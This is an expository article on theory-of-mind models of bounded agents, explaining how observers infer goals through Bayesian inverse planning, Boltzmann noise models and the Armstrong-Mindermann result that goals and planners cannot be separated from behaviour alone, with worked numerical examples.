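# Theory-of-mind models of bounded agents: inferring goals from limited planning and heuristic behaviour

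## How an observer infers goals from imperfect behaviour

Theory-of-mind models of bounded agents are mathematical models of how an observer, either a person or a machine, infers what another agent wants from its behaviour when that agent plans only so far ahead and makes mistakes. "Theory of mind" is psychologists' term for a model of someone else's goals, beliefs and reasoning. For example, if a person walks up to a locked door without the key, an observer who assumes she plans carefully will doubt that she wants what is behind it, because a careful planner who wanted it would have fetched the key first. An observer who suspects she never thought about the lock will instead take her approach as evidence that she does want it. Both observers reason correctly from their assumptions, and neither can tell from this behaviour alone which assumption is right.

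Doubts about the careful planner go back at least to the economist Herbert Simon, whose 1953 RAND Corporation paper, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, proposed a model of rational choice by "organisms of limited computational ability". The 1955 journal version opens by describing traditional theory's "economic man", whom Simon wanted to replace. He knows nearly everything relevant about his surroundings, has stable preferences and can calculate which course of action ranks highest on them. The term "bounded rationality", for decision-making under limits of time, information or computation, followed in 1957. From the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky added a long list of specific ways people depart from rational choice. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) argue that this list made predictions more accurate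 in the situations it came from but harder to extend to new ones, where nobody knows which item will apply.

Most of that work runs forward, from what people want to what they do. An observer has to run it in reverse.

### Reward functions, planners and policies

A reward function describes what an agent wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. A policy is a rule for which action the agent takes in each situation. The planner is the procedure, good or bad, that the agent uses to turn its reward function into a policy. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) write this relation as p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy. Everything about the agent's competence is part of p. For the woman at the door, R contains the value she puts on what is behind it, π produces the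 walk, and p is whatever did or did not bring the key to mind.

The observer sees some of π and wants to know R. Inverse planning is the method of asking which goals would have led the agent to plan the actions seen, and its arithmetic is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The middle factor is the likelihood, the chance that an agent with this goal would have acted this way in these surroundings. The last factor is the prior, how likely the goal seemed before the agent moved. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". The observer computes the product for every goal, then divides each product by their total so that the probabilities add up to one. For a run of actions, the likelihood is a product of one term per step, so each step can reinforce or outweigh the evidence from earlier steps.

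The planner does its work inside the likelihood, since nobody can say what an agent with a given goal would probably do without saying how it plans. An observer unsure of the planner has to average over the candidates:

P(actions | goal) = Σ P(actions | goal, planner) × P(planner)

The weights P(planner) have to come from somewhere, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the agent's behaviour cannot supply them by itself.

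### The Boltzmann model

The commonest way to fill in the likelihood is to suppose that the agent computes correctly how good each action is and then chooses with some randomness. This is the Boltzmann model:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / τ) ÷ Σ exp(Q(s, b) / τ)

Here s is the situation, Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts sensibly afterwards, and the sum runs over every available action b. The temperature τ sets the amount of noise. (Many papers use its inverse, usually written β and called the rationality parameter.) Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another leaves exp of the difference in value over τ, so the odds between two actions depend only on that difference relative to the temperature. The odds in favour of the better action grow exponentially with the difference, so the agent is less likely to make a mistake the more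 reward it would lose.

In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) calculates how temperature affects an agent's choice among three actions worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The agent takes the best action with probability 0.506 at a temperature of 1 and 0.993 at a temperature of 0.1. At very high temperatures the choice becomes uniformly random, and as the temperature approaches zero the agent always picks the best action.

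Two arguments support this formula beyond its convenience. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives it from satisficing, Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose the observer knows only that a person's average reward falls short of the best by some margin. The probability distribution that assumes the least beyond this is the Boltzmann distribution, with a temperature that rises with the margin. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) recounts a second argument, which starts from an agent that is at first indifferent among its actions and can spend only a limited amount of energy on finding out which are good. The agent's best policy has the same form. Both derivations treat the agent's limit as a single quantity. Neither shows that a real person's shortfall is spread over her actions in the way the formula requires, and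 in the locked-door example it is not.

### The locked door in numbers

Suppose a woman wants either A, which is behind a locked door, or B, which is further along the same corridor, and an observer thinks the two goals are equally likely. If she plans ahead and wants A, she would normally get the key first, so she goes straight to the door with probability only 0.1. If she plans ahead and wants B, she goes straight to the door with probability 0.3. When the observer sees her go straight to the door, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that she wants A from 0.5 to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25.

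The observer can also allow for people not always looking ahead. The woman fails to look ahead with probability 0.6, and in that case, if she wants A, she goes straight to the door with probability 0.9. If she wants B, she goes straight to the door with probability 0.3 whether or not she looks ahead, because there is no lock on the way to B for her to overlook. The observer now has to weigh four combinations of what she wants and whether she looks ahead.

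| Goal | Looked ahead? | Prior × likelihood | Probability after the walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.045 |
| A | no | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.614 |
| B | yes | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.136 |
| B | no | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.205 |

Adding the two rows for A gives about 0.66, so the same walk is now evidence for the door. Adding the two rows for "no" gives about 0.82, up from 0.6, so the observer is also more confident that she did not look ahead. The two estimates depend on each other. If she wants A, she almost certainly did not look ahead (0.27 out of 0.29, or 93%). If she wants B, the walk gives no information about her planning, and the probability that she did not look ahead stays at 60%.

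The observer's beliefs about her goal and her planning are correlated, so later evidence about one also changes the other. Suppose she tries the handle, then turns back for the key. She would do this with probability 0.8 if she wants A and 0.1 if she wants B, regardless of how she plans. The probability that she wants A rises to 0.94. The probability that she had not looked ahead also rises, to 0.91, even though a poor planner is no more likely to turn back than a good one with the same goal.

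The weak point in this inference is the figure of 0.6, which the walk itself does not supply. The observer would favour A with any figure above 0.25 and still favour B with any figure below it. The observer has to estimate the figure from knowledge of the woman or of people in general, or by watching her in other corridors.

An observer who assumes full planning cannot account for an agent's failure to look ahead by adding noise, that is, by raising the temperature. Suppose the agent can only go straight to the door or go elsewhere first. Doubling the temperature raises the likelihood of the straight walk to about 0.25 under goal A and 0.40 under goal B, and the inferred probability of A rises from 0.25 to 0.39. That probability never passes one half at any temperature, because noise can weaken a preference between two actions but cannot reverse it. An agent that overlooks the lock prefers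 the worse route.

The higher temperature does make the observer less confident in its wrong inference. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found the same on a larger scale in machines that learn reward functions from people. It reports that overestimating a person's rationality is especially harmful, and that estimating her temperature helps even when her errors are systematic. Later practice has only partly adopted this. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train language models on people's choices between pairs of outputs, still uses the Boltzmann model with one fixed noise parameter for all the choices. The paper proposes varying the parameter so that choices that a bias has probably distorted count for less.

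### Do people reason this way?

The best-known evidence that human observers do something like inverse planning comes from *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, who had proposed the basic scheme in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005). The 2009 paper opens with a woman who walks down a street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically towards one fixed goal, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and set off on the next. Baker and colleagues turned each explanation into a model of the observer, all using the Boltzmann rule. For comparison, they added a shortcut that assumes the agent wants whatever it last moved towards.

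In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot, described as an alien, cross a grid of 17 by 9 squares towards one of three marked objects. A wall stood in the way, and in some displays it had a gap. The animation stopped partway, and the viewers rated how likely each object was to be the goal. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw the longest version of each path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths and predicted which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model's output and the average human judgement.

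| Model of the observer | Judging as the path unfolds | Judging in retrospect | Predicting a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Shortcut: last movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The viewers took account of routes that the alien had not used. Going around a solid wall fitted object A and object B about equally well, but going around a wall with a gap on the way to B counted against B, since an alien bound for B would have gone through the gap. That inference needs some model of planning, which the shortcut lacks. The shortcut's correlation in the first experiment is still only 0.01 below the best, because on most paths the last movement and the whole path point to the same object. In a small group of displays, the latest step was ambiguous but the earlier route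 was not, and people's judgments followed the route.

For the locked door, the temperatures matter more than the correlations. In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted people's judgements best at a temperature of 2, and the changing-goal model at 0.5. The fixed-goal model has to treat every detour as noise, so the alien looks erratic, whereas the changing-goal model can attribute a detour to a change of mind, so the same alien looks fairly precise. The observer can thus explain an odd path by a richer goal or by a poorer planner. Because a long enough list of stops will fit any path exactly, the observer needs some principle that limits how complicated the goals can get, and the model uses a prior against complicated goals. If someone strays a block from her way home once, she has probably just strayed, but if she passes the same corner whether she starts from the office or from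 the doctor's, she probably has business there.

All the models in the study assume that the alien computes the value of its moves correctly, with noise only in how it chooses among them. They therefore can't represent an alien that fails to notice the wall until it gets there. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) aimed to address this by including a limited search for plans in the observer's model of the agent. The study also had few viewers, all from one university's volunteer pool, and they were told in the instructions that they were watching intelligent creatures with goals.

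### Ways of falling short

Failing to look ahead is one limit among several, and an observer who confuses them will expect the wrong thing next time.

Random noise produces errors like those of a typist who knows how to spell a word but sometimes hits a neighbouring key. These errors scatter, so the intended word becomes clear over many attempts. Limited planning causes mistakes mostly where the consequence lies several steps away, as when a cook starts dinner at seven and finds, halfway down the recipe, that the meat has to marinate for an hour. Such mistakes largely vanish from tasks that need only one step. A bias is a systematic departure from the best action for the agent's own goals. For example, a man who intends to go running sets a six o'clock alarm every evening but switches it off every morning. Watching him for longer makes the wrong conclusion, that he has no wish to run, look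 better supported, because the error does not average out. A heuristic is a simple decision rule used in place of full planning, such as joining the shortest queue without looking at what is in the trolleys. The rule usually works well, and an observer who knows it can predict when it will fail.

False belief differs from all of these because the agent's reasoning may be faultless. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a student who leaves his office for lunch on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. He can see a Korean truck in the near spot, but walks past it and around a building until he can see the far spot. He finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean truck. Sixteen viewers concluded that he most wanted Mexican food and had wrongly expected the Mexican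 truck to be in the far spot. Because that truck is absent from the scene, an observer can identify his favourite only by inferring his belief and desire together. The version of the model in which the student always knows where the trucks are could not reproduce the viewers' judgements.

These departures enter the agent's calculation at different points. *Human irrationality* (2021) starts with an agent that computes the value of each state exactly, then models each departure by changing one step of that calculation. The Boltzmann agent uses a softened version of the step that picks the maximum. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, distorts the reward, and a greedy agent counts only the immediate reward. The categories can overlap, because a heuristic applied where it does not fit produces a bias. Ho and Griffiths describe resource rationality, a school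 of thought that explains many heuristics and biases as sensible behaviour for an agent whose computation uses time and other limited resources. On that view, the shopper is right not to inspect the trolleys if inspecting them takes more time than it saves.

Researchers disagree about whether an observer can treat all of an agent's limits as noise. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues against doing so, because if the Boltzmann model cannot explain what people do when their reward is known, inverting it cannot be expected to recover the right reward. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also calls for richer models of bounded rationality. The finding above, that a well-chosen temperature absorbs a good part of many biases, supports treating the limits as noise. The two positions are compatible, since a well-chosen temperature can improve the estimate of the reward without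 making it correct. Some observers are interested in the limits themselves. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) uses inverse planning to estimate how an agent plans, and chooses environments where the agent's actions will reveal as much as possible about its planning.

### Several agents at once

A woman might walk to a locked door without the key because she expects a colleague to bring it. She has planned ahead to reach her goal, and her plan is sound if her expectation about the colleague is. An observer who doesn't consider the colleague will attribute her behaviour to poor planning. If he never comes, she misjudged what he would do, but she still knew the door was locked.

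When there are several agents, the observer must infer what each agent expects of the others, as well as its goal and its limits. Each agent's best action depends on these expectations, and the others may have expectations about that agent too. Goals can also refer to other people's goals. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to scenes in which one agent tries to get up a hill or open a box and a second agent helps or hinders it. To recognise helping, an observer has to know what the first agent is trying to do.

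Bounded agents can reason only so far about what others expect, and level-k models describe where they stop. A level-0 player follows a simple fixed rule, often a random pick. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player the best response to level-1 players, and so on. The standard illustration is a guessing game in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. In Garrido-Merchán's account, level-0 players choose at random and average 50, so a level-1 player names two thirds of that, 33.3, and players at levels 2, 3 and 4 name 22.2, 14.8 and 9.9. Continued without end, the reasoning arrives at 0, the game's only Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. But in a room full of level-1 players the winning number is near 22, so a player who reasons all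 the way to 0 loses to one who stops at level 2. A choice of 33.3 also does not prove that a player cannot think further, because she may believe that the others pick at random.

Quantal response equilibrium relaxes a different part of perfect rationality. It is a state of a game in which each player makes noisy best responses to the others' equally noisy play. The noise follows the Boltzmann model, but the value of an action now depends on what the others do. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Against an opponent who shows heads 70% of the time, heads is worth 0.4 to the first player and tails −0.4. At a temperature of 1 she shows heads with probability 0.69, and at 0.2 with probability 0.98. Her response is part of an equilibrium only if the opponent's 70% is in turn his noisy response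 to her.

A level-k player chooses the best response to its beliefs about the other players, but those beliefs may be quite wrong. Players in a quantal response equilibrium have correct beliefs about how the others behave but respond to them imprecisely. With a single player, there are no others to form beliefs about, and the quantal response equilibrium reduces to the Boltzmann model.

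## What one agent's behaviour can reveal

The observer at the locked door needed to know how often the woman fails to look ahead, but could not learn this from a single walk. Armstrong and Mindermann examine the most favourable case for learning it from more observation, in which the observer knows the environment completely and knows the agent's whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that have not come up. Further watching would add nothing, because the observer can already predict every action. The only remaining task is to split the policy π into a reward function R and a planner p.

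A planner is any function from reward functions to policies, however badly it plans. Every reward lies between −1 and 1. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with the policy π if p(R) = π.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

The first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. A planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives proves this.

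Suppose a woman resolves every morning to skip the cake at work and eats a slice every afternoon. Most people would say that she wants to skip it but gives in to temptation. Under the theorem, she could also want the cake, want to please the baker, or even want rain, because each goal can be paired with a planner that produces the same actions. Her resolution doesn't show which goal she has, since making it is one more action in her policy. An observer who treats it as a sincere report of her wishes has already assumed something about her planner.

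A helper might still hope for some course of action that does reasonably well whatever she wants. The regret of a policy under a reward function is the reward that the policy gives up compared with the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann take over a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents with a corrupted reward signal. Whatever policy π the helper follows, some reward function gives it at least half the largest regret that any policy can have:

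max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

The proof uses the reward function R under which the best and worst policies differ most in value, by an amount M. Under R, the helper's policy falls short of the best by some amount. Under −R, the best and worst policies change places, so the helper's shortfall is its distance from the worst policy under R. The two shortfalls add up to M, so one of them must be at least M/2. For example, suppose that eating cake is worth either +1 or −1 to the woman, and going without is worth the opposite. A helper who always serves cake may fall short by 2. A helper who tosses a coin falls short by 1 on average whichever she wants, and no helper can guarantee a smaller shortfall.

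### Why the simplest explanation does not help

An observer who makes no assumptions can't infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, but this would matter little if a mild assumption solved the problem. The usual choice is Occam's razor. Its most general formal version measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it (its Kolmogorov complexity), and gives longer programs less weight, typically half as much for each extra bit. Armstrong and Mindermann construct rival interpretations of the cake-eater to show that this version would not pick out the ordinary one.

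Three of the rival planner-reward pairs can be built from the policy π alone. The first combines an "indifferent" planner, which produces π whatever the reward, with a reward of zero for everything. The second combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function R_π that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. The third negates both parts of the second. The negative of a planner is the same planner given the negated reward, (−p)(R) = p(−R), so an anti-greedy planner with the reward −R_π also produces π. The paper calls these three pairs degenerate. Negating both parts of the ordinary reading also leaves the policy unchanged, since (−p)(−R) = p(R), which gives a fourth rival with the opposite goals.

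| Explanation | What she wants | How she acts on it | What a helper who believed it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reading (p, R) | To go without cake | Resolves, then gives in | Keep cake away |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Nothing | Follows her routine regardless | Nothing in particular |
| Greedy planner, R_π | To do exactly what she does | Takes the highest immediate reward | Serve cake |
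| Anti-greedy planner, −R_π | To do anything except what she does | Takes the lowest immediate reward | Stop both the resolution and the cake |
| Flipped pair (−p, −R) | To eat cake | Reverses her wishes, then plans as in the ordinary reading | Serve cake |

Each of the three degenerate pairs is at most a small constant more complex than the simplest compatible pair. A program that outputs a compatible pair needs only a few more instructions to output the policy, because it can apply p to R. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. A program that outputs the policy, in turn, needs only a few more instructions to output any of the degenerate pairs.

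The flipped pair may not be near the minimum complexity, but it is about as complex as the ordinary reading, because adding two minus signs turns a program for one into a program for the other. If the ordinary reading takes 100 bits more than the greedy pair, the simplicity prior favours the greedy pair by 2^100 to 1. No observation can change those odds, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

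### How far the argument reaches

Program length depends on the programming language, and in some languages the result is false. A designer could write a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the ordinary reading and every other pair takes a very long string. Complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their propositions to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as negating a reward or searching for its maximum take little code, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled which languages are reasonable. A language that favours the ordinary reading is of little use to an observer, because its designer must already have the answer to build it in. Small differences in complexity also depend on the language. Ten bits change the probability by a factor of about a thousand,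 so a particular language might make an observer quite confident that the woman does not want cake, without any contribution from her behaviour.

Penalising running time as well as length counts against the greedy pair, which is slow, but not against the indifferent planner, which runs the policy only once. To choose among ten desserts, the greedy planner computes the reward of each, and R_π has to run the whole policy each time to check whether that dessert is the one she would take. Armstrong and Mindermann also show how to speed up the greedy pair if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. The planner then detects that the program is a wrapper around the policy, runs the policy once and returns the result.

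Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner also fails, because the zero reward is as simple as a reward can be and the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would admit mixtures that use the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in others.

The weakest step is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the ordinary reading is more complex than the degenerate pairs. Their main argument for it is that the ordinary reading has to specify people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner that captures this has to include the strength of the bias for each person and each kind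 of goods. The ordinary reading therefore contains a detailed table of mistakes in addition to the behaviour, whereas every action is correct under the greedy pair. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about which choices are irrational, both across and within cultures, and that some change their minds when a researcher argues with them, so the table depends partly on who compiles it.

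However, a large amount of information does not necessarily require a long program. If people have something like separate goals and planning machinery, the shortest program for their behaviour may well use both, and it would then need little extra code to produce the table of mistakes. The greedy pair would have to contain the ordinary one in order to compute π, so it would be a few bits longer. Nobody has ruled this out. It would make the ordinary pair only slightly simpler than the degenerate pairs, and it would not help rule out the flipped pair.

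### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

The AI researcher Paul Christiano had reached a similar conclusion in 2015 without the theorems. In what he called the easy goal inference problem, the solver has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and has to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation" to what that person wants. He considered the problem wide open.

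His reason was that accuracy, the usual test of a model, doesn't show which behaviour is a mistake. A perfectly accurate model of the cake-eater predicts that she will resolve in the morning not to eat cake and then eat it in the afternoon. A machine built to do better on her behalf must keep one half of that behaviour and discard the other, and only a model of her mistakes can separate them. Christiano expected such a model to be at least as hard to write down as a complete model of human behaviour. He also doubted that the brain has a single purpose to recover. He wrote that the most likely principled answer to what it optimises is something like reproductive success, which is not the goal that anyone hoping to help her wants to find.

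Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions" about the reward function or the planner, which no observation of behaviour could establish. One such assumption would be that what a person says in the morning reflects her goals better than what she does in the afternoon. People must already share many of these assumptions, since they often agree when they judge each other's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, combined with data, will be enough, but they do not say which ones.

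One candidate is an assumption about what goes on inside the agent, which they illustrate with a poker hand. Alice holds a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, though he has been playing as if he had it. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he will. These opposite goals both lead to a call. Someone who could read her thought process would see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when they are high or when they are low. But that person would still have to assume that the part labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance. Watching Alice play other hands would help in practice, but only because the observer brings further assumptions about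 how people play.

An observer who only wants to predict people does not need any of this. In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", an observer attributes beliefs and goals to a system because doing so helps to predict it. The Alignment Forum post *preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes this from a "preference stance", which an observer takes to give a person what they want.

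In narrow tasks, a crude model of human error may be good enough. Christiano's example was driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of error is about right. He contrasted this with designing a city or running a company. Results on driving have supported him so far. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe a system that inferred drivers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. They believe it is the largest published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning, the machine-learning term for inferring a reward function from behaviour.

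### What remains uncertain once the planner is known

Even an observer who knows the planner cannot recover every detail of the reward. Economists and machine-learning researchers have worked out much of what remains ambiguous, and these ambiguities are milder than the one above. In the simplest case, doubling all the rewards, or adding the same amount to each, does not change how an agent ranks its policies. For a Boltzmann agent, doubling both the rewards and the temperature also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, which has consequences in games.

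A larger ambiguity appears when actions have later consequences. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out a theorem that the economists Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002. It concerns a Boltzmann agent with a temperature of 1 that allows for its own future randomness when it looks ahead. Two reward functions produce the same behaviour in such an agent exactly when they differ by

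r₁(s, a) − r₂(s, a) = Φ(s) − γ × E[Φ(s′)]

Here Φ is any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each situation. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later, and E[Φ(s′)] is the average potential of the next situation. Changing a reward function this way is called potential-based shaping.

Suppose a man can leave his office by the left exit, which leads through a park, or by the right exit, which leads along a street. Both routes take two steps, getting home is worth 10 and γ is 0.9, so each exit is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and he uses them equally often. If the park is now given a potential of 4, the new reward function subtracts 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 when he enters the park and adds 4 when he leaves it. The left exit is still worth −3.6 + 0.9 × (10 + 4) = 9, so his behaviour does not change.

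If roadworks make the left exit lead to the street as well, the original reward function still values that exit at 9, but the shaped one subtracts 3.6 for taking it and never adds it back. The shaped function therefore predicts that he will use the left exit about 3% of the time, while the original predicts half the time. Watching an agent in enough different environments can remove ambiguities of this sort if the observer knows that the agent plans optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann treat their problem as different in kind because all five explanations in the table would still fit the cake-eater's behaviour even if an observer watched him in every possible canteen.

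Economists usually deal with shaping by declaring the reward of one action in each situation to be known, most simply zero. In John Rust's model of when to replace a bus engine, that action is the replacement, whose cost the model takes as given. The observer can then work backwards. The logarithms of the choice probabilities give the differences in value between actions. At the known action, the value of each situation has to satisfy

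V(s) = γ × E[V(s′)] − ln π(known action | s)

This equation has a single solution, and subtracting the discounted future value from the value of each action leaves that action's reward. Kang calls the device a normalization because it rules out no pattern of choices. But it still selects one reward function from the shaped family, and if that function is the wrong one, the error will appear in the roadworks case. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a machine-learning alternative, is meant to learn the split between reward and potential from data. According to Kang, it succeeds only if the reward depends on the situation alone, actions have predictable effects, the situations connect in the right way, and training reaches the exact solution.

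Kang's calculation takes the discount factor γ as known. For any value between 0 and 1, it gives a reward function that fits the same behaviour perfectly, so an observer who assumed the wrong value could not tell from the fit. Suppose a woman chooses between one prize tomorrow and another in two days, and takes the earlier one 62% of the time. At a temperature of 1, she values the earlier prize 0.5 higher at the moment of choice. With a discount factor of 0.5, prizes worth 10 and 18 fit, since 0.5 × 10 − 0.25 × 18 = 0.5. If she does not discount at all, prizes worth 10 and 9.5 fit just as well. A friend who can give her either prize today should give her the second if her discount factor is 0.5, but the first if she does not discount.

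The observer can infer the discount factor by varying the delay, given two added assumptions. Suppose the observer offers her the first prize after one, two and three days, each time against the same fixed alternative. If her discount factor is 0.5, the prize is worth 5, then 2.5, then 1.25 to her. Her choices reveal the two drops in value, 2.5 and 1.25, and dividing the second by the first gives the discount factor. This assumes that the prize is worth the same on each day before discounting, and that she discounts by the same factor from each day to the next. Someone who gives special weight to today would violate the second assumption.

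Part of the original problem remains even in this literature. Kang proves that two versions of the model are statistically indistinguishable. In the economists' version, the agent always picks the best option, but its tastes fluctuate in ways that only it can see. In the machine-learning version, the agent deliberately randomises its choices. If a commuter takes the worse route one day in ten, the economists' version implies that it was the better route for her that day, so a helper who corrected her would harm her.

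### When the model of the agent is slightly wrong

No observer will have an exact model of a real person, so it matters how quickly the inferred reward becomes less accurate as the model gets worse. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) sought necessary and sufficient conditions for the errors that each standard model of behaviour can tolerate. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they examined whether a slightly wrong model leads to a proportionally small error in the reward. They considered both small changes in the observed policy and wrong values for the model's parameters.

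An observer can get some parameters wrong and still rank policies correctly. If the observer of a single Boltzmann agent assumes twice the true temperature, every inferred reward difference doubles, but the ranking of policies stays the same. A wrong discount factor, however, can reverse the ranking, as it did with the two prizes.

How much a small change in behaviour alters the inferred values depends on how often the agent takes each action. With two options, a Boltzmann observer infers that their values differ by τ × ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the first. Suppose a woman with a shellfish allergy would order shellfish once in 10,000 meals if she always read the menu properly, but she sometimes misreads it and so orders it once in 100. The true difference in value is 9.2τ, but the observer infers 4.6τ, so a change of about one percentage point in her behaviour halves the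 inferred dislike. A friend who relies on this estimate might book a restaurant that she would like better by 0.7τ but that has a 10% chance of serving her shellfish by accident, because the friend puts the expected harm at 0.46τ when it is really 0.92τ. If she still ordered shellfish once in 100 meals, the error would grow without limit as the rate without misreading approached zero.

The same one-point change in an even choice, from 50% to 51%, changes the inferred difference by only 0.04τ. In general, a small change in p changes the inferred difference by about τ / (p(1 − p)) times as much. If every probability stays between 0.1 and 0.9, that factor is at most about 11τ, so small errors in the model of behaviour cause only small errors in the inferred reward. This guarantee is weakest for things people almost never do, including many that matter most to them. It also doesn't apply to the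 cake-eater, because the daily lapse is a large departure from the Boltzmann model.

An observer can also assume less about the planner. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace the model of behaviour with a declared limit on how much reward each agent loses. They keep every reward function under which no agent exceeds its limit. Suppose two cooks choose among soup, stew and salad, whose rewards add up to 1. One cook always makes soup and loses at most 0.1, and the other always makes stew and loses at most 0.3. Rewards of 0.5 for soup, 0.3 for stew and 0.2 for salad satisfy both limits. Rewards of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 satisfy the soup cook's limit but not the stew cook's, because stew is then worth 0.5 less than soup. The worse cook's behaviour therefore rules out goals that the better cook's behaviour allows.

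Kim and colleagues prove that each added agent can only shrink the set of candidate reward functions, and that enough varied agents can recover the goals of an optimal agent even if none of them is close to optimal. The proof requires every declared limit to be true. If the stew cook really loses 0.5, the method discards the correct reward function. The limits are not inferred from the behaviour, so they are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though they are easier to state than a full planner. The set also always contains the reward function that values everything equally, which is similar to the zero reward, and Kim and colleagues need additional criteria to avoid selecting it.

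### Agents that are still learning

Many mistakes are temporary. Someone new to a film service may watch a dozen comedies before finding out that she likes thrillers, and an observer who assumes her early choices reflect her tastes will recommend comedies. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about such a viewer from seeing her choices but not how much she enjoyed them.

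The theorems cover two kinds of learner. The first is a no-regret learner, whose average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero as the number of choices grows. The second chooses by the Boltzmann model from her own estimates of the rewards, which approach the true values over time. The observer makes a new guess at every step, and the theorems concern the total error of these guesses.

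| What the observer tries to recover | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Guarantee | Conjectured bound |
| The Boltzmann choice probabilities that the true reward implies | Impossible | Conjectured bound |
| The values of all actions | Impossible | Guarantee |

The guarantee for the no-regret learner comes from a simple method: the observer guesses that her last choice is best and recommends it. The recommendations lag her choices by one step, so if her total loss is at most f(T), theirs is at most 1 + f(T). When she faces several different situations, the observer recommends her last choice in each, and the bound becomes the number of situations plus f(T).

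The observer cannot recover more because agents with different values can behave identically. For example, two film-watchers might both value thrillers at 1, while one values comedies at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. If both happen to choose thrillers every time, they have zero regret and identical records. However long the observer watches, any guess about the value of comedies will be off by at least 0.4 for one of them.

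The Boltzmann learner still chooses comedies now and then, and how often she does so provides the missing information. Her noise makes any single choice harder to interpret, but it makes a long record more informative than a perfect learner's would be. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' method, the observer counts how often she has taken each action so far and finds the rewards that would produce those frequencies. The observer must know the temperature, which fixes the scale of the rewards, and their total, which fixes their level. When the learner faces the same choice repeatedly, the guarantee on values also covers the best action, because if every estimate is within ε of the true value, the action with the highest estimate is at most 2ε below the best. They also conjecture that the total error in the choice probabilities is at most a multiple of √(number of actions × T) / τ.

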